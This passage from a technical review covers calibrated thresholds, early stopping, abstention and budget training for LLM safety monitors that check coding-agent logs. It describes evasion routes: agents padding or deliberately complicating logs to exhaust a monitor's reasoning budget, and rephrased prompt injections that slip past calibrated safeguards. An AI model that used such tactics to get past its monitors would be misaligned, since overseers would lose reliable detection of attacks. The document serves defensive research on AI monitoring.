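Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied conformal risk control to monitors that score another model's output after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They count false alarms per output, not per step, because a long harmless output gives the monitor many chances to raise one. A threshold that causes $k$ false alarms on $n$ harmless outputs is acceptable when $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is within the false-alarm limit. With 999 harmless logs and a 1% limit, the company could accept at most 9 false alarms.

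The false alarm rate stayed within its limit on both safety datasets, but recall depended on the quality of the scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study on a DeepLearning.AI site, reports that with a 20% limit, a monitor using a scorer trained to spot harm token by token caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs. At the same limit, a monitor using a general-purpose guard's scores caught 32% in conversations where people deliberately tried to elicit harm. Random alarms on a fifth of conversations would have caught 20%, so the second monitor was of little use despite its guaranteed limit on false alarms.

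Schirmer and colleagues did not truncate any reasoning. They used one threshold for all steps and suggested separate thresholds as future work. A monitor that gives both natural and forced verdicts would need something similar.

### Ending the reasoning early

A similar bound can determine when to stop a chain of reasoning. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer forced now would match the answer at the full budget. They tested thresholds for this prediction on separate calibration problems, starting with the most cautious, which lets the model reason longest. They loosened the threshold until a statistical test no longer showed an acceptable error rate, and kept the last one that passed. On new problems, the software ends the reasoning when the prediction reaches that threshold.

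They used 500 problems for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. The method removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without reducing accuracy, but it removed at most 20% on three benchmarks that differed from the calibration problems. In one chain, the predicted chance of a match was 72% when the model first reached the correct answer, fell to 48% while it rechecked its work, and then rose to 98.5%. They also trimmed many of the forced answers to 200 characters so that the models couldn't continue reasoning there.

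The guarantee covers whether an early verdict agrees with the one from full reasoning, not whether it is correct. A company could therefore calibrate on unlabelled traffic, but an early verdict that missed an attack would count as a success if the full reasoning missed it too. A version of the probe that predicted correctness instead was overconfident.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, added a lower threshold that rises as the model uses tokens. It stops the reasoning if confidence grows too slowly, on the assumption that the model will probably never solve the problem. They calibrated the thresholds on 50 AIME problems in each of 40 random splits. Thresholds chosen only to meet the target on those 50 problems often exceeded it on new ones, while thresholds corrected for the small sample stayed below it. The lower threshold saved the most tokens when the model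 could solve few of the questions, since a rule that only waits for confidence lets the model use its full budget on questions it can't solve.

A company could use a lower threshold to send difficult logs to a reviewer sooner. It shouldn't use one to clear them, because an agent may have made its log difficult on purpose.

Small tests can make a stopping rule look better than it is. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped a model once its certainty in an answer reached 97%. In a single run on 30 AIME problems, the model's score rose from 15 to 16. Over 64 runs on the following year's problems, it averaged 14.1 correct answers with the rule and 14.3 without it. The rule saved about 1,600 tokens per question at that threshold.

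### Changes in traffic and adaptive opponents

The argument about the 20 logs assumed that the new log was equally likely to be any of them. This assumption fails if the company adopts a new coding agent whose logs are longer, or gives its agents a different kind of work.

Chen and Li's smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, did badly when a rule calibrated on DAPO was applied to the harder Omni-MATH problems. On DAPO, the model gave wrong answers to only 5.0% of problems, already within the 6.5% limit, so calibration imposed no cutoff. The rule therefore accepted every valid answer on Omni-MATH, and the model gave wrong answers to 9.8% of problems under the 4,000-token cap and 12.8% under a cap twice as large. Calibrating on Omni-MATH itself reduced these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

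Some changes do less damage. The corrected thresholds in *Conformal Thinking* stayed within their limits in tests that paired competition mathematics with science questions, although calibrating on short chains and testing on long ones caused problems for the lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues designed their router, which decides which comparisons a grader should reason about, for the worst case within a limited range of input changes.

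An opponent can go outside that range. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examines safeguards that check an agent's tool calls for values planted by prompt injection. A threshold fixed on word-for-word attacks had an average violation rate of 4.8%, and 60% in the worst case, when the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word. Conformal risk control applied to each field of the call kept violations at or below 0.06%, but with a nearly uninformative score, its over-intervention rate was 84%. Recalibrating for a new attack also requires examples of it, which the company gets only after someone has noticed the attack.

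### Abstaining and passing the log on

Whether to give a doubtful answer depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{c}{1+c},$$

which is 50% for $c=1$ and about 95% for $c=20$.

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, used such penalties to test two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 30 AIME problems. They used budget forcing to make every chain exactly as long as its budget, which ranged from 500 to 8,000 tokens. The software accepted the answer only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold.

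When s1 and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation had to answer every question, both improved about equally with larger budgets. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and a confidence threshold of 95%, both scored much higher than when they answered everything, and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation scored clearly higher than s1 at larger budgets. At that threshold, the models gave a few very accurate answers on a small budget and many more answers, with somewhat lower accuracy, on a large one. This is encouraging for abstention after a forced cut, but the test was small, and safety monitors can be extremely confident in their errors.

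Abstention also creates work for reviewers. Suppose the company sends every forced verdict to a reviewer who is always right. The table takes the rates for harmful and harmless logs from the earlier test, in which 20% of chains reached the budget, and applies them to a day's traffic.

| | Test | A day's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful logs | 50 | 100 |
| Forced verdicts to review | 200 | about 17,900 |
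| Missed attacks recovered | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms avoided | 17 | about 1,800 |
| Reviews per recovered attack | 20 | about 900 |

In the test, 200 reviews prevent 27 errors, which seems a reasonable amount of work. On real traffic, reviewers would receive nearly 18,000 logs a day but can check only 1,000.

Extending the budget first is probably better. If the software has kept the unfinished chains, it can continue them instead of restarting them as a doubling schedule would. Allowing each chain up to 4,000 more tokens would add at most 72 million tokens a day to the existing maximum of 100 million. If 3% of these chains were still unfinished after that, reviewers would receive about 540 logs a day, which would leave them some time for ordinary flags.

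In Chen and Li's results, the share of withheld answers also understates the reviewer's workload. Their cutoff withheld answers on 19.3% of the DAPO problems, and 61% of those answers were wrong, so they would be worth reviewing. But the model had given no valid answer to another 39.7% of the problems, so a reviewer who handled every undecided problem would see 59% of the full set.

The overseer can also look for more evidence before involving a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built graders that first judge an answer from their own knowledge. If a grader is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. They calibrated both uncertainty thresholds to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts, which is the stronger kind of limit.

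With an error limit of 20%, searching let a Qwen3-8B grader decide 82% of cases on one set of factual questions, up from 7%. With a 5% limit, the grader could decide almost none of them. Observed error rates stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of grader, answering model and benchmark, and also in a check three months later, when the searches returned mostly different pages. However, the proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, and the main results use the best pair of thresholds found on the calibration data.

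For the invented monitor, the equivalent of a web search would be a tool that looks up the upload address in the project's settings. This could settle the case without 600 more tokens of reasoning. Badshah and colleagues did not test the final step, human review. For graders that compare several answers, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers an option between a verdict and an abstention. The grader returns a shortlist that contains the best answer with high probability, and names a single winner only when the method can certify the choice.

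### Rewarding good answers within a budget

Training can also prepare a model for limited reasoning. L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) states a target length in the prompt, rewards a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for every token by which the chain misses the target. BudgetThinker also rewards correct answers of a suitable length, and it inserts markers into the chain to show how much of the budget remains. AnytimeReasoner cuts each chain at several randomly chosen budgets, forces an answer at each and rewards the correct ones.

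In the older theory's terms, L1 and BudgetThinker are meant to produce a contract algorithm, since the model is given its limit, and AnytimeReasoner is meant to produce an interruptible one. AnytimeReasoner's training is therefore closest to the situation of a monitor that the software cuts off without warning.

Before calibration, Chen and Li trained with a simpler reward of 1 point for a correct answer under the cap and nothing otherwise. They made only 50 updates on 400 problems. On DAPO, the 8-billion-parameter model then answered 41.4% of problems correctly, up from 28.6% with ordinary budget forcing. Wrong answers also rose, from 10.6% to 18.9%, so accuracy among the answers given fell from 73% to 69%. The training mainly led the model to answer more problems in time, and the additional problems were probably harder.

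Penalising wrong answers during training also reduced correct ones. When a wrong answer lost 1 point and running out of tokens lost none, wrong answers fell to 10.2%, correct answers fell to 29.4%, and the share of responses that ran out of tokens rose from 36.1% to 58.2%. This happened because, under the break-even formula, a penalty of 1 makes running out of tokens score better than answering any problem the model gets right less than half the time. The model then makes fewer attempts at hard problems and has fewer chances to learn from them.

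Even after Chen and Li calibrated a cutoff for both models, the one trained with the simple reward had a 26.8-point margin of correct answers over wrong ones, compared with 19.6 points for the one trained with the penalty. A monitor trained with heavy penalties for wrong verdicts might similarly learn to return no verdict. A company that penalises wrong verdicts in training should therefore also penalise missing verdicts.

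### Better unfinished reasoning or an earlier finish

A model can score higher at a fixed budget because it finishes more often or because its unfinished reasoning has become more useful. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing two runs on the same question at the same token count and recording whether each had finished. Pairs in which neither run had finished show whether the unfinished reasoning had improved.

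They first gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. Its chains became 12 to 17% shorter, but accuracy at the same truncation point did not consistently improve. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median chain on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

An instruction to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better. On MMLU-Pro with a cut at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0), so the unfinished reasoning had also improved a little. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

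Lower effort settings mostly made OpenAI's gpt-oss models finish earlier. At 512 tokens, low or medium effort was 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate than high effort. Most of that gain came from questions where only the lower-effort run had finished. Where neither run had finished, none of the differences in accuracy was clearly above or below zero.

The lower-effort answers were also sometimes very confidently wrong. When it ended, the lower-effort run gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21 to 36% of cases, compared with 0.2 to 12% for high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. A monitor that made such errors could score an attack far below any threshold the company might reasonably set.

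For ordinary traffic, the company may not care which kind of improvement it gets, since both produce more correct verdicts by the deadline. The difference matters when an agent pads its log. If the log is long enough to exhaust the budget anyway, an earlier finish doesn't help, and the forced verdict depends on how useful the unfinished reasoning is.

### Trials on monitors and graders

Budget training for safety monitors has so far focused on teaching them when to reason. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to decide this separately for each policy it checks. Whenever the guard reasoned during training, the software also generated a verdict without reasoning for comparison. Training gave the largest reward to reasoning that corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty to reasoning that made a correct verdict wrong. Without this comparison,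 the guard soon reasoned about nearly everything.

| Mode | Average F1 | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.3 | 116 |
| Chooses when to reason | 90.3 | 669 |
| Always reasons | 89.7 | 1,069 |

Letting the guard choose whether to reason used over a third fewer tokens than making it always reason. Never reasoning saved far more tokens and lowered the score by only 1 point, so the main argument for letting the guard choose is that reasoning helped most on the harder policies.

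*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests something closer to a forced verdict. Its guard, CoLaGuard, reasons in six internal steps that produce no text. When the researchers cut these steps short and read the label, average F1 rose steadily from 80.9 with no steps to 83.8 with all six, so stopping early lowered it by at most 2.9 points. But every input gets the same six steps, whereas a written chain may need many more tokens for one log than for another.

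| Remedy | Tried on monitors or graders | Tried on questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a bound on errors | Schirmer and colleagues; Badshah and colleagues; *Beyond Aggregate Risk* | Chen and Li |
| Early stopping with a bound | – | *Thought calibration*; *Conformal Thinking* |
| Abstaining after a forced cut | – | Jurayj and colleagues; Chen and Li |
| Searching for evidence when unsure | Badshah and colleagues | – |
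| Training to answer within a budget | – | L1; BudgetThinker; AnytimeReasoner; Chen and Li |
| Choosing when to reason | Kazemi Rad and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | – |
| Cutting internal steps short | *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* | – |

None of these trials calibrates a cutoff for forced verdicts from a monitor that writes out its reasoning. The company could calibrate one on its own logs, but its earlier test contained only 30 attacks with forced verdicts. To limit missed attacks to 5% with so few examples, it would have to set the cutoff high enough to withhold all 10 verdicts that wrongly called an attack harmless. That cutoff would also withhold every correct "harmless" verdict whose confidence was no higher than the highest among those 10.
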